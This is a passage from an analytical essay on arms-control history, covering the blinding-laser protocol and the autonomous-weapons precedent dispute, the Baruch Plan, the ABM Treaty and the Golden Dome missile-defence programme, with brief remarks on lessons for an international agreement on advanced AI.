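American officials also had reason to fear the weapon in other hands. The Marine Corps warned that enemies with adjustable lasers could stop its troops from using optical devices or even looking toward the enemy. The Red Cross experts thought rich countries would have the weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, and the organization later told delegates that a mass-produced laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Human Rights Watch's 2015 paper *Precedent for Preemption* argues that this reasoning helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers. As with biological weapons, the strongest power had little use for the weapon and could expect weaker enemies to gain more from it.

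Dazzling lasers, which remained legal, can also often achieve the same military purpose as blinding ones, as Crootof (2015) notes in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. American forces used dazzlers in Iraq. The physical difference between the two is small, since a beam that dazzles at one distance can blind at a shorter one. Two specialists quoted by Human Rights Watch thought it almost impossible to dazzle someone in daylight without lasting damage. In July 1998, the month the protocol came into force, Human Rights Watch warned in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) that new dazzlers could prove to be "blinding laser weapons in disguise".

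Anti-sensor lasers raise a similar problem. Such a laser jams an electronic sight, but it does not damage ordinary binoculars, whose lenses concentrate the beam on the user's retina. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone this way is deliberate, so the exemption for incidental injuries cannot cover it. That seems the better reading of Article 3, but Article 1 still has a gap because it refers only to "unenhanced vision".

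In practice, armies gave up the open use of lasers against the naked eye but kept most of the hardware. The United States went further than the ban required by canceling the rifle laser, which it could have defended as an anti-sensor device. Public pressure had made the weapon politically harder to keep, and its military benefit was too small to outweigh that pressure.

### The dispute over the precedent

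*Precedent for Preemption* urged governments to follow the example of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and ban fully autonomous weapons. The paper pointed out that both kinds of weapon offended the public conscience, threatened civilians and were likely to spread. It added that the 1995 protocol had not harmed legitimate laser technology, such as weapon guidance and eye surgery.

Crootof replied within weeks. She merged her own list of factors with Watts's into twelve conditions that favor a ban, and found that blinding lasers met most of them. The ban was narrow and clear, the weapon's effects were well understood, and other lasers could replace it. For autonomous weapons, she found only one condition in favor, which was that campaign groups were engaged. Armed forces already used some of these weapons, which could work where people could not survive or react in time, and governments had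 not agreed on how to distinguish them from the systems that campaigners wanted to ban. Crootof does not weight her conditions either, but that matters less when nearly all of them point the same way.

Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and concluded that this made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. Perhaps it does, but states will also be less willing to give up a weapon that could transform warfare. Crootof has the stronger argument on the chances of a ban, as opposed to the need for one.

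*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt work toward AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Its commentary on the treaty's first article cites Protocol IV as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. The protocol's legal terms are a poor precedent for this, because they do not restrict development, and the states that wanted a ban on production failed to get one. Later events fit the comparison somewhat better, since the United States stopped its rifle laser and Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87 from the market.

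Some features of the case could recur with weapons of much higher military value. Governments acted while the lasers were still prototypes, before armies had trained with them and built plans around them. A leading power changed its position in a few months, partly because it expected its advantage to be temporary. With a more valuable weapon, however, a government might decide that even a temporary lead was worth having.

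The way the negotiators defined the ban is harder to copy. They could forbid one purpose, blinding, and still permit very similar devices for other purposes. The draft superintelligence treaty restricts how capable an AI system may become, and that capability makes the system useful for everything else.

Protocol IV's lack of verification is its least transferable feature. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement under which cheating would go undetected survives only if cheating brings little gain. A state could secretly stockpile blinding lasers without breaching Protocol IV, and its rivals could tolerate the risk because the lasers would not decide a war. Scher and colleagues evidently see the difference, since they make verification central to their draft.

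It is also uncertain whether the ban came before the weapon's first use, as China's delegate and many others have said it did. An American military intelligence center thought it "highly probable" that lasers had caused eye injuries in the Iran–Iraq war, possibly through deliberate use of tank rangefinders against troops. The CIA claimed that Soviet forces had blinded Chinese soldiers with lasers in 1969 and, later, fighters in Afghanistan, according to Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters*, but the agency has blacked out the details. If these reports are right, the protocol stopped a weapon from spreading after a few early uses, which would still be an achievement, though a less unusual one than banning a weapon before its first use.

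### Compliance and the spread of anti-drone lasers

The United Nations lists 109 parties to the protocol. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had ever violated it and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth judged in 2022 that the ban had "worked remarkably well to date".

Neither of the best-known allegations since then is a proven breach. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Military Using Blinding Laser Weapons* reported that China's official military newspaper had described the country's "blinding laser weapons" in December 2015, and that an American official was concerned that they violated the protocol. The newspaper said the weapons could blind targets at short range and damage night-vision equipment. That description could fit a forbidden laser or a permitted one, and the protocol lets China own either. Radio Free Asia's *Philippine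 Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023) reported that the Philippine Coast Guard had accused a Chinese vessel of blinding some Philippine crew members with a laser in February 2023. The blindness was temporary and the two countries were not at war, so the protocol's main prohibition did not apply.

Much more powerful lasers have entered service against drones. South Korea began deploying a 20-kilowatt model in December 2024, at a reported cost of $1.45 a shot. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* (2025) that Article 1 is very unlikely to cover such weapons, because nobody designs them to blind. The duty to take precautions still applies, but Boothby expects it to be easier to meet when the beam points at the sky.

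Shrivastav's *US Laser Weapons Deployed In Strait Of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the United States had deployed lasers in the strait by July 2026. C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026) reports that the country has also used them at home, and that two incidents in Texas in February led the Federal Aviation Administration to close nearby airspace. The agency and the Pentagon then tested a laser's automatic shut-off and gathered data on the risk to aircrews' eyes, and in April they agreed on safety controls. By late August the military had shot down three drug cartel drones near the Texas border, officials told International Business Times for *The Is U.S. Using Lasers As Part Of Its Air Defense* (2026).

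A beam that misses a drone keeps going and may dazzle a pilot, and one that hits a shiny surface can scatter and blind people nearby, as the engineer Iain Boyd explains in Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work*. Such injuries would be lawful if the army had taken feasible precautions. An army that deliberately aimed the same laser at soldiers' eyes could call the injuries accidental, and the protocol has no procedure for checking whether that is true.

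## The Baruch Plan and the failure to abolish the atomic bomb

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. Less than a year later the American government, still the only one with the weapon, offered to give it up, and the Soviet Union proposed that all countries ban it. Biological weapons and blinding lasers had doubtful military value, but nobody doubted the power of the atomic bomb. Both governments publicly supported abolition but could not agree on the order of the steps toward it.

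### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. Five consultants, including Chester Barnard, did most of the work. David Lilienthal, who had run the government's Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired them, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. In March 1946 they published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

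The consultants assumed that inspection alone would fail. They proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Countries could still operate power reactors and do peaceful research under license. This would make inspection much simpler, because anyone else who enriched uranium would be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to work out why they were doing it. Violations of the Biological Weapons Convention are harder to identify because its ban depends on purpose.

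The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the system collapsed.

The scheme had gaps. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that would make it useless for bombs. They admitted that a skilled state might reverse the process, and the idea never worked, as Zaidi and Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the talks' lessons for governing later technologies. The consultants also did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs or what would happen to its existing ones. In the text reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they openly acknowledged that any plan for control would probably hasten the end of the American monopoly, which they said was going to end anyway.

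### Baruch's changes

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their plan. For example, he left mining and refining to private industry, although the Authority was still to control supplies of uranium and thorium. He presented his version to the 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

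A more important change concerned punishment. The consultants had relied on openness and cooperation to make states comply, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto for the five permanent members of the Security Council. He worried about how quickly a violator could build a bomb. A country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own soil might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants among countries, which the consultants intended as insurance against a collapse, would therefore also have made cheating faster.

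Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all thought the fight over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, however the Security Council voted. They were right about enforcement. But the Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered at the UN and the veto was its main protection, so Baruch had made the plan harder to accept for very little gain.

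The other important change concerned timing. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its full know-how only once a system of control was working effectively. But the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium among its earliest tasks. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could walk away after the survey having given up very little.

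### Gromyko's counter-proposal

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a draft treaty five days later. The parties would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would have six months to pass laws punishing violators. The translation kept by the Marxists Internet Archive contains no provision for inspection. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

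Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, responded by listing earlier failed prohibitions on poisoned wells, exploding projectiles and expanding bullets. He also noted that the major powers had gone on researching gas and bacteria after signing the protocol of 1925.

The Soviet position on inspection did shift. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose all verification. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, shows from Stalin's cables that in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. By June 1947 the Soviet delegation was offering periodic visits to mines and plants, with rights to weigh and analyze materials, and special inspections if a breach was suspected. But the Soviet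 Union did not give up its preferred order of steps. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reports that in March 1947 Gromyko still wanted existing bombs destroyed before anyone signed a treaty on control.

### Who disarms first

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium. The United States keeps its bombs and may make more. | The United States destroys its bombs within three months. |
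| Next | In stages, the Authority brings uranium and thorium supplies under its control and takes over the running of dangerous plants. | Each state passes laws to punish its own violators. |
| Last | The United States stops production, disposes of its bombs and shares its full know-how. | Inspectors start work under a separate treaty, an offer Moscow added later. |

If the American process had broken down after the first stage, the United States would still have had its bombs, and would also have known where Soviet uranium came from and perhaps how far the Soviet program had got. Wallace complained to Truman in July that these were Moscow's only two bargaining chips, and that Washington wanted both revealed before it decided whether to continue.

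The information would have endangered the Soviet Union as well as being useful in bargaining. American planners knew so little about the country that they had great trouble choosing targets there, and several senior American generals of the period favored using force to keep Moscow from getting the bomb. An inspector's map of atomic sites would have given them a target list. If the plan had broken down later, the Soviet Union would have been hardly better off, because it would have handed control of its uranium supplies and dangerous plants to an Authority that Skobeltsyn expected the Americans to control in practice, while the Americans still had their bombs.

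If the process the Soviets proposed had broken down after three months, the United States would have had no bombs and no way to check what Soviet laboratories were doing. It was also sending its troops home, while the Soviet army still had some 175 divisions after its own demobilization. American officials doubted that the remaining Western forces could hold Europe without the bomb. The United States would have kept its engineers and could have rebuilt its arsenal faster than any other country could build a first one, so its exposure would have been temporary if it found out in time that it needed to rebuild.

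Timely warning of cheating was unlikely, since even the first Soviet test surprised most American analysts. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a ban is possible with such poor detection only if cheating brings little gain. Destroying the American bombs first would have increased that gain, because a successful cheater would have been the world's only nuclear power for a while.

Inspectors could have helped with detection, but inspections involve a trade-off between transparency and security. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence. The trade-off also applied to the United States, because an honest inventory at the start of the process would have shown the Soviet Union how weak the American deterrent was. In January 1946, a joint planning committee assumed that it could use 196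 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

Officials considered smaller first steps. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture* (2012) describes a memo by Baruch's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, on whether the United States should stop making bombs immediately. A pause would have removed one Soviet objection, that the Americans could keep building bombs during the transition, but it would not have given Washington any information about the Soviet program.

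### The vote and the Soviet test

On December 30, 1946, the commission voted 10 to 0 for a report that included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko again called for an early treaty banning the weapons, while the majority wanted the ban to be part of a wider treaty on control, according to a news account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The vote had no practical effect, because the report went on to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks continued into 1948, but OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as dead by early 1947.

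The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. By 1959 the superpowers' arsenals had passed 10,000 weapons.

### Why the talks failed

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened in February and March 1946, when the American public learned of a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the deadline for their withdrawal, and Winston Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. These events help explain why Truman had lost interest in a deal by the middle of the year. They can't explain Stalin's decision to build the bomb, because he had ordered a crash program in August 1945, before any of them.

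That program is also the best evidence of how highly Stalin valued the weapon. It was under way before the talks began, and one historian estimates that it cost more in absolute terms than the American one, in a country wrecked by war. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Stalin's spending. Most historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. On this view, the Soviets resisted inspection partly because they had decided to build the bomb and inspectors would have found the program. Stalin's late acceptance of inspection on paper is weak evidence against this view, since Holloway warns that the cables do not show that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

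It is less clear how much the Americans valued the bomb. The army expected it to be significant but not transformative against Soviet ground forces, and Byrnes had found that it did not make Soviet negotiators more willing to compromise. Still, Time reported in May 1946 that American officials saw it as a restraint on Soviet power politics. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes Truman's refusal to "throw away our gun" before being sure that others could not arm. Baruch and his team thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no deal to a weaker one. Meanwhile, the country kept making bombs and tested two at Bikini Atoll in July. Wallace warned in a letter, reprinted by History Matters, that to the rest of the world the United States must appear to be paying lip service to peace.

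A more hopeful reading, in an article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nearly four decades later, is that the failure ended humanity's last chance to return to a world without nuclear weapons. So few bombs existed that the United States could not have hidden a significant number. This is a good argument that inspectors could have verified American disarmament in 1946 far more easily than at any time since, but it does not show that Stalin had a reason to stop building.

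Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. They think a deal would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces. That seems right, but it limits what the case can prove. The bomb's military value may well have been enough to prevent abolition, but so may Soviet secrecy or mutual distrust.

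### A lead in hand and a lead in prospect

The military-value claim predicts that states will not renounce a weapon like the atomic bomb, and they didn't. It does not explain why the United States, the only state with the bomb, made the more detailed offer to give it up, or why the Soviet Union rejected that offer when it had no bombs of its own.

For the United States, much depended on how long its lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, expected three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In a study published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that American preeminence would fade and that the country should therefore act before others had bombs. If they were right, rival bombs would soon cancel each other out, and it made sense to trade the lead away while it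 was still worth something. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and had influence with Truman, usually estimated twenty years, which would have left no reason to hurry. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the first American test.

In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, the outgoing secretary wrote that when the Soviet Union built a bomb mattered much less than whether it would then be a willing partner. He wanted to approach Moscow directly and accepted that this might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner.

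Even if every state had carried out the Baruch Plan honestly, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build a bomb. If the treaty later collapsed, the United States could have rebuilt its weapons before the Soviet Union developed its own. A ban would thus have preserved part of the American lead while ending the Soviet attempt to catch up. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants tried to deal with this by proposing to share know-how and spread the plants among countries, but those steps would have given up the American lead before Washington could be sure of Soviet compliance.

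Two rivals may not agree to abolish a weapon while only one of them has it, even if it would give neither an advantage once both did. The leader still has an advantage to protect, and the follower expects to remove that advantage by building the weapon too. Once both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, they agreed to limits but not to abolition.

### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these years for guidance on other powerful technologies, including AI. They are struck by how far the idea of international control got. An international body running atomic plants on national soil would have been far more intrusive than anything in the UN Charter. Yet the Baruch Plan made this proposal official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, because the shock of the bomb and the recent war had made people willing to consider radical proposals.

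Much of the support was shallow, however. Some officials wanted public credit for trying or a chance to blame Moscow for the failure, and they dropped the idea when it required sacrifices. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for allies among officials about to leave office, since Stimson made his boldest proposal just before retiring.

Their lesson about secrecy bears most directly on military value. Groves based his twenty-year estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium and would not share the details, so few people could challenge him. Truman did not know how many bombs the country had. A government's judgment of a weapon's worth can determine whether it will negotiate, and here that judgment rested on bad information that officials had little chance to correct.

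Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the Baruch Plan is a single case and that AI differs from nuclear technology in several ways. Private companies do most AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Peaceful nuclear energy was mostly a hope in 1946, while AI already has large civilian uses. Nuclear tests and the nuclear supply chain are also easier to monitor than AI development. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of AI would level off, which would give the leader in AI less reason to stop and its rivals more reason to fear being left behind.

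## The ABM Treaty and missile defences that cancelled out

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming warheads, so it could leave a rival nuclear power no longer certain that it could strike back. A country with a good enough system might attack first and survive the retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing ABM systems in the 1960s. In 1972 they agreed to cap them at a level too low to protect either country, and the cap lasted thirty years. The usual explanation is that each side could have cancelled out the other's defenses by building more missiles.

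### How a missile defense worked

The first serious American design, Nike-Zeus, used slow interceptors that had to launch long before a warhead reached the atmosphere. In space a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defenders could not tell which to shoot at. The radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects at once.

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (1966) described the two layers of the successor system, Nike-X. Large fixed radars that steered their beams electronically would track many objects at once. Spartan, a long-range interceptor, would meet the attack at altitudes of up to 280 nautical miles (about 520 kilometers) and explode a nuclear warhead, whose X-rays could destroy a hardened enemy warhead five to ten miles away. Sprint, a faster interceptor that could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, would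 attack whatever got through and fell into the atmosphere, where air resistance separates simple decoys from warheads.

McNamara expected problems to remain even after about 100 test shots. Attackers would invent better decoys. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, including the defender's own, would create regions that radar could not penetrate, and nobody knew how many blasts the Soviets would need to blind the system. Engineers could test a defense against a massed attack only in computer simulations. An attacker could also explode warheads on the ground outside a defended city and let the wind carry the fallout in.

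The attacker also chooses the targets. Suppose short-range interceptors protect 25 cities and each interceptor stops one warhead. An attacker who builds ten more warheads can aim all ten at any one city, so the defender needs ten more interceptors at every city, 250 in all. Spartan's long range was meant to ease this problem, but Spartan was also the layer most vulnerable to decoys and blackout.

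### What it cost to defeat one

McNamara estimated in his memorandum that a light version of Nike-X, with 1,200 Spartans and 1,100 Sprints, would cost $9.9 billion to build, though past experience suggested that the real cost would be 50 to 100 percent higher. If the Soviet Union started an all-out war in 1976, this system would reduce American deaths from 100 million to 15 million if the Soviets had not reacted to it, but only to 90 million if they had added 200 mobile missiles. A heavier version, at $19.4 billion, would reduce deaths to 10 million, but 650 extra Soviet missiles would raise them to 75 million.

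The cost of the Soviet response depended on how much damage Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten to deter an American attack. The first two columns below give McNamara's estimates. The third applies his ratios to the $9.9 billion system as an illustration.

| American deaths that Soviet leaders think enough to deter | Soviet cost of offsetting each American dollar | Soviet cost of offsetting $9.9 billion |
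|---|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 | $2.5 billion |
| 33 million | $0.50 | $5.0 billion |
| 44 million | $1.00 | $9.9 billion |
| 55 million | $1.25 | $12.4 billion |
| 66 million | $1.67 | $16.5 billion |

McNamara's conclusion about missile defense required only that the Soviets could afford a response and were determined to make one, and he thought it virtually certain that they would respond. It did not depend on offense being cheaper than defense, although people often summarize the argument against missile defense that way. On these figures, offense was cheaper only if the Soviets were content to threaten fewer than 44 million deaths.

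The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to build the system anyway. According to the Office of the Historian, they argued that saving some lives and protecting some of the American missile force would justify the expense. McNamara's own numbers partly supported their argument, since the heavier system would still have saved 25 million people after the Soviet response, but the Soviets could have kept adding missiles.

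The United States was already reacting to Soviet defenses in this way. The Soviets were building an ABM system around Moscow that would have 96 launchers by about 1970. As a hedge against a much larger Soviet defense, the United States sped up work on a new submarine missile and ordered land-based missiles that could each carry three separately aimed warheads. McNamara projected that the United States would have 6,931 missile warheads by 1976.

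Missile defense is an unusual kind of cancelling weapon, because a rival can cancel it by adding missiles instead of building its own defense. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this makes a deal easier. A country that secretly built a defense would gain little if its rival noticed in time to add warheads, and the large radars took years to build.

### From Glassboro to Moscow

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at first found the American argument offensive. In early 1967 he asked British ministers what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to a record published by the National Security Archive. In the same conversation he said he fully understood the view that one side's defences stimulated the other side.

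President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara made the case to Kosygin that June at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that Kosygin blamed offensive weapons for the world's tension and was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Johnson replied that he wanted to limit both, and repeatedly asked for a date for talks. Kosygin wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first.

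In September, McNamara told an audience in San Francisco that a heavy American system would lead the Soviets to build enough missiles to "cancel out our defensive advantage", as quoted in University of Toronto Libraries' *18 September 1967*. In the same speech he announced a lighter system. A press report, *U.S. TO BUILD MISSILE DEFENSE BUT STILL WANTS ARMS CONTROLS*, gave its cost as $5 billion and its purpose as defense against China. The two positions were consistent because China was too poor to respond as the Soviets could, and his memorandum had estimated that a light system would reduce American deaths from an attack by 25 Chinese missiles from 5 million to none.

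Moscow agreed to talks too late for Johnson, who was leaving office. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, uses the Nixon administration's papers to trace what happened next. Nixon had promised voters strategic superiority, and in March 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed Safeguard, a twelve-site system. In August the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites soon, so they began to favor a treaty that would limit the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had approved. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviets immediately agreed in principle to a low limit.

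The Pentagon then regretted the offer. When senators seemed willing to fund more sites to protect missile fields, Laird and Packard pushed for a treaty that would allow the United States four sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators later lowered this to two for one, but the Soviets insisted on equality, and Nixon concluded they would accept nothing else.

### The treaty's terms and its two sites

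Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972, along with an interim agreement on offensive missiles that left the number of warheads per missile unlimited. Under the ABM Treaty, according to the State Department's outline, neither side could build a nationwide defense or a base for one. Each could defend its capital and one field of intercontinental missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one at a missile field in North Dakota.

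The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) adds that the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart, so that they could not combine into a regional shield. The treaty also banned developing defenses based at sea, in the air or in space. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors.

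Each side checked the other with satellites and other equipment outside the rival's territory, and a joint commission discussed complaints, so the treaty avoided the transparency-security trade-off. But satellites could not always show what a system was for. In 1966 American analysts had identified at least 22 complexes of a Soviet system known as Tallinn but could not agree on whether it was meant to shoot down bombers or missiles. Maurer describes how the negotiators dealt with this ambiguity by defining how powerful certain radars could be and how each side could test its anti-aircraft missiles. A complete ban would have been simpler to verify, but the Pentagon accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that it could keep testing.

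The American Safeguard site in North Dakota became fully operational on October 1, 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down. The Army had deactivated the interceptors by early 1976. The Soviet Union kept and modernized its Moscow system.

The most serious breach was a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which American intelligence discovered in 1983. It stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed it was for tracking spacecraft, but admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty and later dismantled it. The radar was probably meant to fill a gap in early warning, not to start a national missile shield. The United States discovered it well before it could work, and such early detection makes agreements on these systems fairly safe.

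### Why the two governments signed

One explanation is that both sides had accepted mutual vulnerability. If neither can protect its cities, neither can gain by striking first. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, notes that the strategist Thomas Schelling saw the 1972 agreements this way, and was dismayed when both sides kept developing more accurate missiles with more warheads. Cameron thinks the wish for stability only partly explains the talks. He argues that the superpowers also wanted to contain the spread of nuclear weapons and growing unrest over the costs of the Cold War, both of which threatened their joint dominance.

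Bernard Brodie, another strategist, gave a plainer reason in 1976, which Michael Krepon summarizes for the Stimson Center. Brodie doubted that arms control could do much about the probability of war, but he thought it could save money, and he saw the ABM Treaty as a prime example of avoiding waste on expensive systems that did not work well. The vote to close Safeguard supports his view, because Congress could have kept the one site the treaty allowed if it had thought the system useful.

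Maurer argues that some American officials wanted the treaty because they thought it would give the United States an advantage. Laird and Packard believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defense than the Soviets could build, and they expected the treaty to hold the Soviets back until Congress would pay for one. The Pentagon and the National Security Council staff insisted on a clause allowing a party to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, and the treaty did not restrict research. Secretary of State William Rogers and the arms control director, Gerard Smith, supported the same limits because they thought missile defenses were inherently dangerous. The two groups could compromise because the treaty restricted defenses immediately but kept open the option of building them later.

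Maurer's account has the best documentary support on the American side. It also complicates the military-value claim, which assumes a state has a single judgment of a weapon's worth. Rogers and Smith expected the Soviets to cancel out any American defense, while Laird and Packard thought a defense would be valuable one day and settled for a low cap because of the Senate. By then many of the system's critics shared McNamara's argument, so the cancelling effect still mattered, but partly through domestic politics. Soviet motives are harder to establish, and Maurer calls the evidence on them limited and mixed.

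### The American withdrawal

In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test space-based defenses and argued that the ABM Treaty's text allowed it, but the technology was not ready. By the late 1990s many of the officials and analysts who had seen the treaty as a temporary tool thought interceptors were good enough to deploy. They also worried about small missile forces in states such as North Korea. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty, and Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on December 13, 2001, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The withdrawal took effect six months later.

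A limited defense had become more valuable because the likely attacker had changed. The Soviet Union could have responded to each American interceptor by adding warheads, but a poor country with a handful of missiles would find that much harder. McNamara had made the same calculation about China in 1966. The threat from a third country gave the United States a reason to leave the treaty, even though the treaty still made sense between the two original parties.

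Russia could also do little to punish the United States for withdrawing, because its economy and armed forces had shrunk badly in the 1990s. President Vladimir Putin called the American decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, and in May 2002 he signed a new treaty with Bush to reduce nuclear forces. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

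### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defense of the whole country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. He later said this program, now called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to AP (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

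Interceptors in orbit account for 60 percent of that. They would hit missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight, before the missiles could release warheads and decoys, which would avoid one of Nike-X's main problems. But because satellites in low orbits keep moving, most would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the CBO's finding that engaging ten missiles at once would take 7,800 interceptors. Each would last about five years, so the country would need roughly 30,000 over two decades.

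The space layer would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage in a single wave. If the cost rose in proportion, an enemy that could launch ten more missiles at once could force the United States to spend another $743 billion or accept that the extra missiles would get past this layer. That is a far worse exchange than any in McNamara's table. *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the CBO's assessment that a full-scale attack by a major power would overwhelm the whole system.

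The Pentagon's actual plan is more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on the design. In September 2026, Guetlein said the priority was defending against a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). Decapitation means a surprise strike on national leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, will link existing defenses against these attacks. The second, due by 2035, will rely on newer technology. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests in a prize competition for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

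Russia and China have both added weapons that could defeat a larger American defense. In 2018 Putin presented several, including a maneuvering hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as a response to American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The United States then had only 44 land-based interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack, so Russia was reacting to what American defenses might become. China has roughly tripled its stock of warheads since 2020, to more than 600 by American estimates, and has built hundreds of new missile silos. A limited defense threatens a small arsenal most, although China has other reasons to expand. In May 2025 the two governments jointly called the American plan for a larger defense "deeply destabilizing".

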